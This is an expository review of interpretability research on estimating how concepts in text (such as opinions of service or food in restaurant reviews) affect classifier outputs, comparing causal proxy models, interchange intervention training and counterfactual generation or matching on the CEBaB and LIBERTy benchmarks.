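P can learn from matched reviews even when they differ widely. One match for the lobster review might be a single enthusiastic line and another a long, lukewarm account, and N may rate them quite differently. When the same input has several targets, P minimizes the total cross-entropy by outputting their average. P therefore learns roughly the average of N's outputs on the matches, and much of the variation between diners cancels out. Averaging over ten matched reviews helped the matched-review baseline in a similar way.

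Averaging doesn't remove a difference that all the matches share. If everyone who praises the service is a regular who writes "as always", P will learn the combined effect of the praise and that phrase.

The version trained on matched reviews still uses some human edits, because Wu and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking the proxy's cosine error on a separate set of reviews with human-edited versions. The proxy starts as a copy of N, so training it also requires access to N's weights, although the losses use only N's outputs.

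### Borrowing the service from another review

In the second version, the signal is part of the internal state P has when it reads a different review. BERT places a special token in front of every text, and the classifier predicts from that token's final state. After each of BERT's 12 layers, the token's state is a list of 768 numbers. Wu and colleagues divide the list after layer 10 into four slices of 192 numbers and reserve one slice for each aspect.

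Suppose again that the lobster review and its friendly version are a training pair. One training step needs a third text, the source, which can be any review with good service. Take the invented review "Bland soup and a noisy room, but lovely staff":

1. P reads the source, and we save the 192 numbers in its service slice.
2. P reads the lobster review as far as layer 10, where we overwrite the service slice with the saved numbers.
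3. Layers 11 and 12 process the altered state and produce an output.
4. N reads the friendly version of the lobster review, and the loss compares the two outputs.

Replacing part of a network's state with the state it has on another input is called an interchange intervention. The loss is

L_swap = CE(N(x′), P(x with the service slice of s)),

where s is the source. At the start of training, the service slice has no particular connection with service, because nothing in N's training put that information there.

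The loss makes P store information about the service in the slice because the slice is P's only source of information that the service should now be good. If P stored this information elsewhere, the swap would not change the output correctly. In the invented example, P would still predict an average of about 3.8 stars when the target is about 4.6.

P must also stop using the original complaint. The word "rude" is still in the lobster review, and layers 11 and 12 can get information about it from the other tokens' states. If they do, the prediction stays too low, so training pushes P to let service affect the output only through the service slice.

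The soup creates a third pressure, which keeps opinions about anything else out of the service slice. The target is N's output on a review with excellent lobster, regardless of the source's soup. If the service slice also encoded the opinion of the food, the bland soup would pull the prediction away from the target. Ideally, the source would differ from the original on every other aspect, but Wu and colleagues don't require this. Diners who like the service often like the food too, so this pressure is probably weaker than it could be.

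When training on matched reviews, Wu and colleagues also include pairs in which the "counterfactual" is the original review. For the lobster review, the source is another review that describes bad service, and the swap should leave the output unchanged. This teaches P to treat complaints about the service as interchangeable.

An additional loss helps to organise the slices. A small classifier reads each slice and has to predict the label of its aspect:

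L_label = Σᵢ CE(label of aspect i, classifier's prediction from slice i).

The full objective is L_mimic + L_label + 3 L_swap. L_label makes the opinion of the service readable from the slice, but later layers might still not use it. Only L_swap makes the output depend on the slice. For BERT trained on human edits, removing L_label raised the L2 error only from 0.45 to 0.47, while removing L_swap raised it to 0.79.

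The position and size of the slices matter too. Wu and colleagues tried every second layer and slices of 1 to 192 numbers. Later layers generally worked better, but for BERT and RoBERTa the last layer was slightly worse than the best earlier one, perhaps because the network needs some layers after the swap to process the new information. Larger slices helped, with diminishing returns. Wu and colleagues appear to have used results on the test reviews to choose the best settings, which may make the reported errors slightly too low.

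To explain a new review, we draw a training review with the desired opinion of the service, replace the new review's slice with the training review's, and again subtract N(x) from P's output. The estimate depends somewhat on which training review we draw, though a perfectly trained proxy would give the same estimate for any training review with that opinion.

### Causal abstraction

Interchange interventions began as a way to test hypotheses about how a trained network works. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* uses the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One hypothesis is that it first adds x and y, stores the sum at a location L, and then adds z. The test is to run the network on (4, 5, 6), save the state at L, and substitute it for the state at L in a run on (1, 2, 3). If L holds x + y, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12.

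The hypothesis is a small causal model with a variable for the intermediate sum. The small model is a causal abstraction of the network if every such swap in the network has the same result as the corresponding swap in the small model, and the same is true of the small model's other variables. The small model leaves out most of the detail but correctly describes what happens when its variables change.

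The right place is hard to find because, as Stanford AI Lab points out in an introduction to the method, a large network has an astronomical number of possible places and combinations. In *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) avoid the search by choosing a place in advance and training the network to use it, which they call interchange intervention training.

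Their smallest example shows why correct outputs are not enough. A network should answer "true" only if both of its inputs, a and b, are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, it computes

h₁ = 0.45a + 0.05b and h₂ = 0.05a + 0.5b

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs, since the sum is 1.05 when both are true and at most 0.55 otherwise. The hypothesis is that h₁ represents a and h₂ represents b. On the input (true, false), h₁ is 0.45. If we put this value into the run on (false, true), where h₂ is 0.5, the answer should be "true", because a is now true and b already was. But the sum is only 0.95, so the network answers "false". Each value had been relying on a small contribution from the other input.

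The network gets 26 of the 32 possible swaps right, or 81.25%. A single training update on the failed swap raises this to 100% and leaves all four ordinary answers unchanged.

In a larger network, backpropagation starts at the output and splits at the swapped state into two branches, one through the source's run and the other through the original's. For the reviews, the first branch trains P to encode the opinion of the service in its slice, and the second trains it to keep that opinion from affecting the output by other routes.

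Geiger and colleagues also tested the method on pictures of four handwritten digits, in which the first digit determines which of the other three is the correct answer. The test pictures showed digits in positions where they had never appeared in training. Ordinary training scored 0%, with or without added classifiers like those in L_label. Interchange intervention training scored 94%, or 96% with the classifiers. This required swaps between different positions in the picture as well as within the same position, and accuracy was 0.09% without them.

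The BERT test used artificial sentence pairs for natural language inference. Training on additional examples made the labels almost perfectly accurate, but most of the swaps still failed. Interchange intervention training brought label accuracy and the success rate of the swaps close to 100% when the chosen place was in layer 6 or later. The software library *pyvene* (2024) supports this training for models such as GPT-2, and *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) uses it to predict glucose levels in people with type 1 diabetes.

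Geiger and colleagues prove that if the swap loss is zero for all pairs of inputs, the small causal model is an abstraction of the network. This guarantee doesn't apply directly to causal proxy models, because they have no small model to supply the correct answer after a swap. They use N's output on an approximate counterfactual instead, so flaws in that text affect the target.

The training also organises P but not N, so finding information about the service in one slice of P is no evidence that N stores it in one place. A causal proxy model can be faithful to how N's output responds to a change of opinion, but it does not describe the internal steps by which N produces that output.

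### What this changes compared with word scores

The proxy estimates the effect of an opinion without anyone having to decide which words express it. Nobody has to divide the score of "excellent" between the lobster and the decor, because the proxy has separate signals for food and ambience, and its training targets come from reviews in which only one of the two opinions changes. The proxy can also estimate the effect of the complaint in "We asked for the bill three times", if the training data contain enough similar complaints for P to recognise it.

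The proxy's signals cover replacing a concept's value as well as removing the concept, so "service becomes positive" and "service becomes unmentioned" can have different effects. Two classifiers that differ only in their reaction to "friendly" have the same deletion scores, but they would get different proxies because their outputs would differ on training reviews with friendly waiters. INLP and CausaLM also work with concepts but cover only removal. *Causal Abstraction* notes that such removals test whether a model uses a concept but don't show how the model uses it.

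Finally, N receives only complete reviews that people wrote or edited, so the explanation doesn't depend on how it responds to masks, fragments or vectors halfway between two words. P does receive unusual inputs, including reviews that end with a learned token and states assembled from two reviews, which may not correspond to any single text. But P has trained on thousands of these inputs. This meets the condition in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that a model's training must include the kinds of change used to explain it, without requiring N to be retrained.

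## Do causal proxy models explain better, and at what cost?

Wu and colleagues tested their proxies on CEBaB's human-edited reviews. The table gives the average L2 errors of the estimated effects for four models being explained (lower is better). The token proxy adds a learned token to the review, and the slice proxy replaces part of its internal state with the same part from another review.

| Method and counterfactual data | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
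|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, none | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| S-Learner, matched reviews | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| GPT-3, matched reviews | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| Token proxy, matched reviews | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Slice proxy, matched reviews | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| S-Learner, human edits | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| GPT-3, human edits | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.49 |
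| Token proxy, human edits | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Slice proxy, human edits | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.54 |

Both proxies beat the best earlier method on all four models, with either kind of training data. For BERT, always predicting "no effect" would give an error of about 0.8. The best earlier method did only slightly better, while the proxies trained on human edits nearly halved the error.

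Human edits were clearly better training data than matched reviews, but the test may exaggerate their advantage. If editors tend to make the rest of a review slightly more positive when they remove a complaint, a proxy trained on edits can learn this pattern, which would lower its measured error because the test edits come from the same project.

### What produced the gain?

The earlier methods used no counterfactual texts, so the proxies may have done better because of their data. To check, Wu and colleagues gave the same data to S-Learner, which predicts N's output from a review's four aspect labels. Its error on BERT fell only from 0.74 to 0.73. They conclude that the proxies' gain most likely comes from training on N's counterfactual outputs, not from having more reviews.

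This comparison is weaker than it looks because S-Learner makes little use of the extra data. It reduces every review to four labels, so it gains little from more reviews, and it ignores the link between an edited review and its original. A more informative baseline uses those links by averaging N's measured change over all training pairs with the same new opinion, such as good service. It then gives every review that average as its estimate. With human edits, its error on BERT was 0.80, so the pairs alone do not produce the gain either, and the estimate must also depend on how each review is written.

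GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, meets both conditions without further training. Wu and colleagues showed it six reviews with their human edits, asked it to edit a new review in the same way, and ran N on the result. This method matched the proxies on BERT, came close on RoBERTa and GPT-2, and beat them on the LSTM, so a low error on this test doesn't require a trained proxy. Wu and colleagues caution that using GPT-3 for every explanation may be too slow and expensive, though they paid only $50 for about 4,000 rewritten reviews.

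GPT-3 did much worse when its examples were matched reviews. The two reviews in each pair come from different diners, so GPT-3 learned to write a new review instead of editing the old one. Given a review by a diner who had been excited to visit a celebrity chef's restaurant and left disappointed, GPT-3 wrote "The service was amazing and the food was alright." A proxy does better with matched reviews because it averages over many matches per review, while GPT-3 saw only four pairs.

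Other experiments show that the slice proxy's accuracy depends on its training and on the content of the swapped slice. Swapping slices in the original BERT, without training a proxy, gave an error of 0.80. For RoBERTa with human edits, drawing the source review at random, whatever its opinion of the aspect, raised the error from 0.47 to 0.72. On BERT, choosing the source by a classifier's predicted label gave an error of 0.43, about the same as with human labels, so the source does not need a human label.

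### A random network gets the direction half right

The proxies also did well on the other two measures, cosine distance for the direction of an effect and norm difference for its size. Each cell gives the cosine distance first:

| Method and counterfactual data | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method, none | 0.59 / 0.44 | 0.58 / 0.45 | 0.59 / 0.40 | 0.64 / 0.50 |
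| GPT-3, matched reviews | 0.51 / 0.35 | 0.53 / 0.36 | 0.52 / 0.34 | 0.57 / 0.41 |
| Token proxy, matched reviews | 0.46 / 0.39 | 0.46 / 0.42 | 0.47 / 0.32 | 0.50 / 0.42 |
| Slice proxy, matched reviews | 0.45 / 0.38 | 0.47 / 0.45 | 0.46 / 0.30 | 0.50 / 0.41 |
| GPT-3, human edits | 0.36 / 0.25 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.40 / 0.24 | 0.44 / 0.30 |
| Token proxy, human edits | 0.35 / 0.24 | 0.38 / 0.26 | 0.37 / 0.23 | 0.45 / 0.34 |
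| Slice proxy, human edits | 0.36 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.29 | 0.39 / 0.27 | 0.46 / 0.36 |

Wu and colleagues report that both proxies beat the earlier methods by a large margin in every setting, but with matched reviews, the slice proxy for RoBERTa only tied the best earlier method's norm difference of 0.45. GPT-3 with matched reviews also estimated effect sizes better than either proxy did on BERT and RoBERTa.

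The cosine distances need more caution. A slice proxy for BERT with random weights, which has learned nothing about reviews, scored 0.52, better than the best earlier method. It scored this well because its estimate and the true effect both subtract N(x). The estimate is P's output minus N(x), and the true effect is N(x′) minus N(x), so the two tend to point in similar directions whatever P outputs.

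For example, with the invented probabilities used before for the lobster review, N(x) is (0.02, 0.05, 0.20, 0.59, 0.14) and the true effect of a friendly waiter is (−0.02, −0.05, −0.15, −0.24, 0.46). A useless proxy that gives every rating a probability of 0.2 would estimate the effect as (0.18, 0.15, 0, −0.39, 0.06). The cosine distance between this estimate and the true effect is 0.56, compared with 1 for an estimate perpendicular to the true effect.

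A fairer standard for BERT is therefore 0.52. The proxies trained on matched reviews beat it by 0.06 or 0.07, and those trained on human edits by 0.16 or 0.17. The L2 error doesn't have this problem, since the random network's was 0.81, about the same as the error from predicting no effect.

### A proxy that explains itself

Because P also learns to copy N's ordinary predictions, a developer could use P in place of N. Wu and colleagues measured P's accuracy at predicting the ratings with macro-F1, which gives each of the five ratings equal weight. The original BERT scored 0.70, and its proxies scored between 0.67 and 0.70. The proxies for RoBERTa and GPT-2 also scored about as well as the originals. The LSTM's proxies were less reliable, and one scored 0.54 compared with the original's 0.60.

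They then tested whether P can predict its own reaction to an edited review. These are the L2 errors for proxies trained on human edits:

| Proxy and what it predicts | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-2 | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token proxy, N's reaction | 0.45 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Token proxy, its own reaction | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.46 |
| Slice proxy, N's reaction | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
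| Slice proxy, its own reaction | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 |

The slice proxy has an advantage here. When it reads the friendly version of the lobster review, it should store "good service" in its service slice. A swap puts much the same information in that slice, and the same later layers process it in both cases. The token proxy has no such shared route, so its response to the token resembles its response to the friendly review only because training pushed both towards N's output.

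With matched reviews, the token proxy was no better at predicting itself than at predicting N. All 12 of its errors, for three measures on four models, match its errors on N to two decimal places. Either this proxy reproduces N almost perfectly or the figures contain a copying error.

Replacing N with P makes the explanation apply to the model that produces the ratings and lets the developer change how that model works. Wu and colleagues swapped in food slices from reviews that don't mention the food, to make the opinion of the food affect the rating less. The correlation between that opinion and the rating fell by 57.5%, but the correlations for other aspects changed as well. An auditor who has to examine N can't replace it with P.

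Later papers train language models to predict their own behaviour, though without causal proxy models. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) fine-tuned models to predict, among other things, how removing part of the input affects a target model. A copy of the target did this better than other models, including more capable ones, which supports starting a proxy as a copy of N. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) trained a model on explanations of its original version's behaviour and found that, as the model's behaviour changed, its explanations changed to match. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change their answers. The models also became much better at predicting whether their answer would change if a hint were removed, which they weren't trained to do.

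### "Loud" and "delicious"

The slice proxy also allows a new kind of word score. Wu and colleagues apply integrated gradients to P, starting from a baseline of padding tokens, but count only the part of the gradient that passes through one aspect's slice. If H is the slice and xⱼ is a number in the input embeddings, that part is

∂P/∂H · ∂H/∂xⱼ.

A word can then have a different score for each aspect. In the lobster review, "excellent" could have one score through the food slice and another through the ambience slice.

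Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a review with complaints about loud music and tasteless decorations but praise for the friendly waiters and delicious pasta. When they explained the output for a positive rating, "loud" had the most negative score through the noise slice. "Delicious" counted in favour through the food slice, as did "friendly" and "waiter" through the service slice. However, "delicious" also got a high score through the service slice, even though it describes the food. The original BERT and a proxy trained without the swap loss did not show these contrasts.

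This evidence comes from a single illustrated sentence, and the proxy used for it was trained without L_label, the loss that makes each aspect readable from its slice. The diner in that review loved the pasta, but the appendix gives food a score of −0.88 for the full slice proxy, compared with +1.11 in the main example. The scores also leave out any influence that bypasses the slices by passing through other tokens' states. They may help a developer debug P, but they are weak evidence about how P works and even weaker about N.

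### Somebody has to name the concepts

Despite their faults, word scores are better than causal proxies for finding unsuspected shortcuts, because they cover every word in a text. A proxy is limited to concepts that somebody labelled in advance, so a CEBaB proxy could not reveal that a classifier reacts to the name of a celebrity chef.

Concepts missing from the list may also distort the estimates for those on it. In *MCCE*, Gao and Chen (2024) examined this with one of the few outside tests of causal proxy models. They hid the labels of one or two of CEBaB's four aspects and trained token proxies on human edits of the others. Hiding a second aspect raised the average cosine distance from 0.56 to 0.60 on BERT and from 0.57 to 0.61 on RoBERTa, while the L2 error barely changed.

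Gao and Chen's method, MCCE, doesn't use counterfactual texts but did about as well as the proxy. It fits a linear model to N's output, using the known labels and "pseudo-concepts", which represent information in N's internal state that the labels don't capture. With two aspects hidden, the L2 errors on BERT were 1.02 for MCCE and 1.01 for the proxy. On Llama 3, a newer generative model, they were 0.82 and 0.81. This casts some doubt on the value of training on counterfactual texts. But all the errors are much larger than those in Wu and colleagues' test. The matched-review baseline, for example, has an error of 1.52 on BERT, compared with 0.81 in that test. The two tests must differ in some way that Gao and Chen don't explain.

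Missing labels should matter less for a proxy trained on human edits. An editor who changes only the remark about the waiter leaves the remark about the bill alone, even if price has no label. Hiding an aspect also removes its edits from the training data, which could explain the small loss of accuracy. Missing labels are a more serious problem for matched reviews, because matching two reviews on an aspect requires knowing what each says about it.

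### A new proxy for every model

Gat and colleagues call the need to train a separate proxy for each explained model "a major disadvantage". A company would need a new proxy each time it updated its classifier, and ten proxies to compare ten classifiers. Counterfactual texts, by contrast, work for any model that accepts them as input.

However, the edited reviews can be reused, so only N's outputs and the training have to be redone. Wu and colleagues trained for at most 30 passes over fewer than 20,000 human-edited pairs, which is modest for a model like BERT. To estimate an effect, a trained token proxy needs only one run in addition to N's run on the original review, while KernelSHAP may need thousands of runs. Proxies are therefore a better choice when one model has to be explained many times. They seem much less practical for the largest language models, because even one copy takes a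 lot of compute to train, and the standard method can't be used if the developer keeps the weights private.

### Only restaurant reviews

The four explained models provide some evidence that the results don't depend on a particular architecture, but they all rated the same short restaurant reviews from CEBaB, which Gao and Chen also used. Toker and colleagues point out that CEBaB's texts are simple and that its four concepts have no complicated relationships.

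Their own benchmark, LIBERTy, contains synthetic job applications, medical posts and interviews with nurses, averaging more than 300 words. Each dataset has at least eight concepts, some of which affect others. For example, an applicant's gender can affect their education and work experience, which affect how qualified they are. Changing the gender in an application may therefore require changing the education too. An editor who keeps everything else the same would then produce the wrong counterfactual, and a proxy trained on such edits would learn the wrong effect.

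Toker and colleagues tested eight explanation methods on LIBERTy, but none was a causal proxy model. The proxy's design isn't limited to restaurants, and in principle it could learn the combined effect of gender and education from suitable pairs. But LIBERTy provides only 500 texts per dataset for training an explanation method, and no counterfactuals. Few pairs of those texts would differ in only one concept, so a proxy would have much less to learn from than on CEBaB. The ranking of methods can also change between the two benchmarks, since generated counterfactuals did better than matched texts on CEBaB but worse on LIBERTy.

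### Same outputs, different reasons

A proxy can predict N's outputs without computing them in the same way. Suppose N takes a star off for the word "but" and ignores the complaint. If complaints about the waiter nearly always follow "but" in the training reviews, P can do well by learning that better service adds a star. Editing the review "Rude waiter. Excellent lobster." to make the waiter friendly would not change N's rating, but P would predict an extra star, and the user could not tell from P's output that the prediction was wrong.

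For someone who only wants to know how N's rating would change, the internal difference matters only when it makes P's estimate wrong. They can check by editing a sample of new reviews, running N on the original and edited versions, and comparing the changes in N's ratings with P's estimates. A sample that includes complaints without "but" would expose the error in this example. The check measures how often P's estimates are wrong, and by how much, on reviews like those in the sample.

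## Can counterfactual texts explain a model without a proxy?

If every review came with a good edited version, nobody would need a proxy to explain the model N. Gat and colleagues propose two ways to approximate these versions without paying editors. A large language model can rewrite the review, or an encoder can search a collection of real reviews for the best substitute.

### Which opinions must stay the same

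Suppose we want to know how a friendly waiter would change N's output on the lobster review. Asking a language model to "make the service positive" is not enough, because it might also describe the lobster more favorably, and the change in N's output would then reflect both edits.

Real reviews have the same problem, because a diner who is enjoying the evening tends to like the waiter, the food and the room. That enjoyment is a confounder, a cause that affects both the concept of interest and, by another route, the output. It can't be observed, but holding the other opinions fixed blocks its influence. For the lobster review, the food and ambience must stay positive and the noise unmentioned.

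The star rating must be free to change because it partly depends on the service. A language model told to keep the review at four stars might describe the lobster as worse to compensate for the friendly waiter.

The general rule is the back-door criterion, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl devised. The fixed variables must not include anything that the concept causes. They must also block every path between the concept and the output that starts with an arrow pointing into the concept. One such path runs from the service back to the evening, then through the food and the text to N's output.

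A mediator is a variable through which the concept affects the output. CEBaB's causal graph has no arrows between the four opinions, so none of them mediates another's effect. But if the waiter was so slow that the lobster arrived cold, part of the effect of the service passes through the food. Holding the opinion of the food fixed measures the direct effect of the service, and letting it change measures the total effect. Both are legitimate quantities, so the instructions have to specify which one to measure.

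Gat and colleagues illustrate this with a patient who reports a cough, a sore throat and a loss of taste. One disease can cause both the cough and the loss of taste, so they treat the loss of taste as a confounder. A bad cough can also irritate the throat, which makes the sore throat a mediator. GPT-4 changed only the cough when it was told to weaken the cough and keep the other symptoms. When theitself prompt said that a cough could affect the throat, GPT-4 clearly eased the sore throat in one version and barely changed it in another. Generating several versions helps, but the versions may still not reflect how often a milder cough really comes with a milder sore throat.

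### A space in which the right review is nearest

For matching, an encoder φ turns each text into a vector, and the cosine similarity s measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. To explain the effect of good service, the method searches only reviews that praise the service and selects the one most similar to the original.

An ordinary encoder is a poor judge here, because it may prefer a review that mentions lobster to one with the right opinions. Gat and colleagues therefore train their own with four kinds of text. Their examples for the lobster review, from most to least similar as the encoder should see them, are:

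| Kind of text | Example |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual written by ChatGPT | Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter. |
| Valid match | A cozy atmosphere with great pizza and service. |
| Edit of the wrong concept | Excellent lobster and rude waiter. |
| Invalid match | Too expensive for a loud chaos with bland food. |

The third text omits the decor and keeps the rude waiter. It shares most of its words with the original, so an ordinary encoder would probably rank it above the valid match. The new encoder should rank it below that match, but above the last text because it keeps the original diner's style.

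The training objective has six terms, one for each pair of kinds. If s₊ is the original's similarity to the text that should be closer, and s₋ its similarity to the other, the loss for one such pair is

−log [e^(s₊/τ) / (e^(s₊/τ) + e^(s₋/τ))],

with τ = 0.1. When the similarities are 0.8 and 0.7, the loss is 0.31. When they are the wrong way round, it is 1.31, so training pulls the first text closer and pushes the second away.

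On the real collection of reviews, most of this design did not matter. Gat and colleagues removed each kind of text from the training in turn, then all the edited texts at once, and the average L2 error stayed between 0.65 and 0.67. Replacing the human labels with ChatGPT's made no difference either. The choice of training texts mattered more when the researchers added other texts to the collection. With the human-edited versions added, the error was 0.13 for the full objective and 0.26 for an encoder trained without ChatGPT's counterfactuals. With edits of the wrong concept added, the error was 0.70 for the full objective and 0.83 for an encoder trained without such edits.

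### Ten reviews are better than one

Gat and colleagues tested both approaches on CEBaB, explaining three BERT-type classifiers and two Llama 2 chat models. These errors are averages over the five models and the three distances (L2, cosine and norm difference):

| Source of the stand-in text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| T5, a small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, shown three human edits | 0.30 | 0.28 |
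| ChatGPT, shown none | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matching with the learned encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Random review with the same other opinions | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matching with an encoder trained to predict the rating | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Random review with the new opinion | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated texts were far better than matched ones. T5 may have benefited from learning the habits of the project's editors, who also wrote the test edits, but ChatGPT did nearly as well without seeing any of their edits.

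Using ten texts instead of one reduced the error of every method. Ten random reviews gave an error of 0.54, almost as low as the 0.52 from one review chosen by the learned encoder. Averaging ten independent errors cuts their variance to a tenth, but each further match is a worse substitute for the counterfactual text. For DistilBERT, the learned encoder's error began to rise at around 20 matches, and with 100 it was as high as with one.

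The encoder trained to predict the rating did no better than choosing reviews at random. It places reviews with similar ratings close together, so it tends to pick one that N rates much like the original, which makes the effect look too small. In practice, this holds the rating fixed, which violates the back-door criterion.

The learned encoder was limited mainly by its collection of about 730 reviews. When the collection included the human-edited versions, the encoder's average error over the three distances was 0.09, so it usually found the right text when the collection contained one.

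These results also allow a rough comparison with causal proxy models. The two papers tested separately trained classifiers, but the simple matched-review baseline has an L2 error of 0.81 on BERT in both. The other L2 errors are:

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Token proxy, trained on matched reviews | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Learned encoder, ten matches | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Token proxy, trained on human edits | 0.45 | 0.46 |
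| ChatGPT without examples, one text | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| T5, one text | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| T5, ten texts | 0.36 | 0.34 |

On this benchmark, training a proxy for each model does not improve accuracy. ChatGPT given no examples was about as accurate as a proxy trained on nearly 20,000 pairs, which fits the earlier result with GPT-3.

Matching with the learned encoder took 0.03 seconds per explanation, compared with 0.84 for T5 and about 2.5 for ChatGPT. Gat and colleagues describe matching as up to 1,000 times faster, but that figure comes from a test on 100 reviews, which the encoder processed together and ChatGPT apparently rewrote one at a time. Sending ChatGPT the requests in parallel would narrow the gap.

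### A benchmark that knows how its texts arose

The edits in CEBaB are people's guesses about what a diner would have written. In LIBERTy, Toker and colleagues avoid such guesses by generating the texts from an explicit causal model. The three datasets are for predicting workplace violence from interviews with nurses, predicting a disease from medical posts, and grading job applicants' personal statements.

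In the job applications, for example, an applicant's education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate) and follows the equation

education = 0.4 × (race + age group + gender) + noise,

rounded to a whole number in that range. Take a white woman (race 2, gender 0) in the middle age group (1), with noise of 0.2. The result is 1.4, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. GPT-4o then writes her statement from all her attributes, a template and a persona, which supplies details such as her reasons for choosing the career.

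To create the counterfactual in which she is a man, Toker and colleagues keep the noise, template and persona, change gender to 1 and recompute everything that depends on it. Education becomes 1.8, which rounds to a master's degree. GPT-4o then writes the new statement without random sampling. Education is a mediator here, so the counterfactual captures the total effect of gender.

They tested eight methods on five explained models: DeBERTa (another relative of BERT), T5, a small Qwen2.5 model, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o. Causal proxy models were not among the eight. The table gives the average results of the seven methods that explain individual texts. Order-faithfulness measures how well a method ranks pairs of concept changes by their true effects, so 1 is perfect and a random order would score about 0.5.

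| Method | Error | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, encoder trained to predict the label | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted probabilities of concept values | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Matching, standard sentence encoder | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, DeBERTa without further training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Texts generated by Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.55 | 0.49 |
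| Erasing the concept from the model's internal state (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Generation, which was clearly the best method on CEBaB, ranked the effects no better than chance here. The best method here was matching with an encoder trained to predict the label, although the same approach had done only as well as using random reviews on CEBaB.

Some of that method's lead is specific to one of the models it explains, which, like the method's encoder, is a DeBERTa trained to predict the label. The method's error was 0.16 on that model but 0.48 on GPT-4o, where the standard sentence encoder's error was 0.53. The test did not include Gat and colleagues' learned encoder, the best matching method on CEBaB.

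The comparison also put generation at a slight disadvantage. Each matching estimate averages three texts, while generation appears to use one. Toker and colleagues say they chose the best of four prompts, but in their trial on job applications, another prompt had a lower error (0.54 against 0.57) and better order-faithfulness (0.58 against 0.54). These differences are too small to explain why matching on predicted concept values, which both benchmarks tested, did much worse than generation on CEBaB but clearly better on LIBERTy.

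Generation did somewhat better at ranking concepts by their average effect over a whole dataset, but its order-faithfulness of about 0.62 was still below the best matching method's score of about 0.84. The eighth method, ConceptSHAP, scored about 0.41 on the three models it could explain. Gat and colleagues proved that approximate counterfactuals rank average effects correctly if their errors cancel out, but the errors in Gemini's counterfactuals apparently did not.

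### Why did the ranking reverse?

Toker and colleagues argue that CEBaB rewards resemblance to human editing. Its editors changed as little as they could, and a language model asked for an edit does the same, so their edits naturally agree. LIBERTy's counterfactuals follow equations that Gemini has no access to, so it can't infer that the applicant would have a master's degree if she were a man. Matched applications come from the same process as the counterfactuals and reflect its patterns.

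Gat and colleagues' second test can't settle the question, because it also favors a language model that edits in the expected way. They had GPT-4 rewrite tweets to suggest a different age, gender or job, and used these rewrites as the true counterfactuals. ChatGPT's edits again had a lower average error than matched tweets, 0.39 against 0.59.

Unknown knock-on effects don't seem to be the whole problem, because generation did worst on the medical posts, where five of the seven symptoms affect no other symptom. Its order-faithfulness averaged 0.36 there, compared with 0.58 on the interviews and 0.52 on the job applications. Llama-3.1 lowers the medical average with a score of 0.10, which is below what random ordering would give. Perhaps many edits left Llama's answer unchanged, so the estimated effects were tied. But even without Llama, generation averaged only 0.43 on the medical posts.

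The way LIBERTy's texts are written may be part of the reason. GPT-4o writes each counterfactual from scratch instead of editing the original, so details other than the chosen attribute can change. In one published pair, the only attribute that changes is the applicant's socioeconomic background, from low to medium, but the new statement also mentions leading teams and raising a brand's visibility, which the original does not. If a model gives a higher grade for leadership, LIBERTy counts the increase as an effect of background. GPT-4o also wrote the applications available for matching, so they too may give better-off applicants more impressive careers, which Gemini's edit of the original would not do. LIBERTy may therefore reward resemblance to GPT-4o's writing, much as CEBaB rewards resemblance to human editing.

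Toker and colleagues answer the general worry about synthetic texts by arguing that faithfulness concerns how the explained model reacts, so the equations need not describe the real world. They also had 13 people check samples. The raters scored the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for plausibility as an original and its counterfactual, and found 94% of the intended attributes in the texts, though only 85% in the job applications. This defends LIBERTy well as a measure of how models react to its texts, but it doesn't show that matching would also win on texts by many people, where the candidates would not all come from one writer and one set of equations.

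For short reviews whose concepts don't affect one another, the evidence favours generating counterfactuals with a language model. Where one attribute changes others, the language model has to capture those effects correctly, and a large collection of labelled texts from the same source may work better. Both approaches require someone to specify the concepts and how they are related. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) tries to automate this step by finding concepts in example texts, generating chains of counterfactuals and learning a causal graph from them. But that graph describes how the explained model relates the concepts, and those relations could be incorrect, for example on whether a cough irritates the throat.

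### Reading a model's biases from the texts

LIBERTy's counterfactuals can also show how strongly a model responds to an attribute, without any explanation method. Toker and colleagues change one attribute and add up the absolute changes in the model's output probabilities. For gender in job applications, this sum averaged 0.43 for DeBERTa and 0.21 for GPT-4o. They conclude that GPT-4o and Llama react less to demographic attributes, probably because their developers trained them to.

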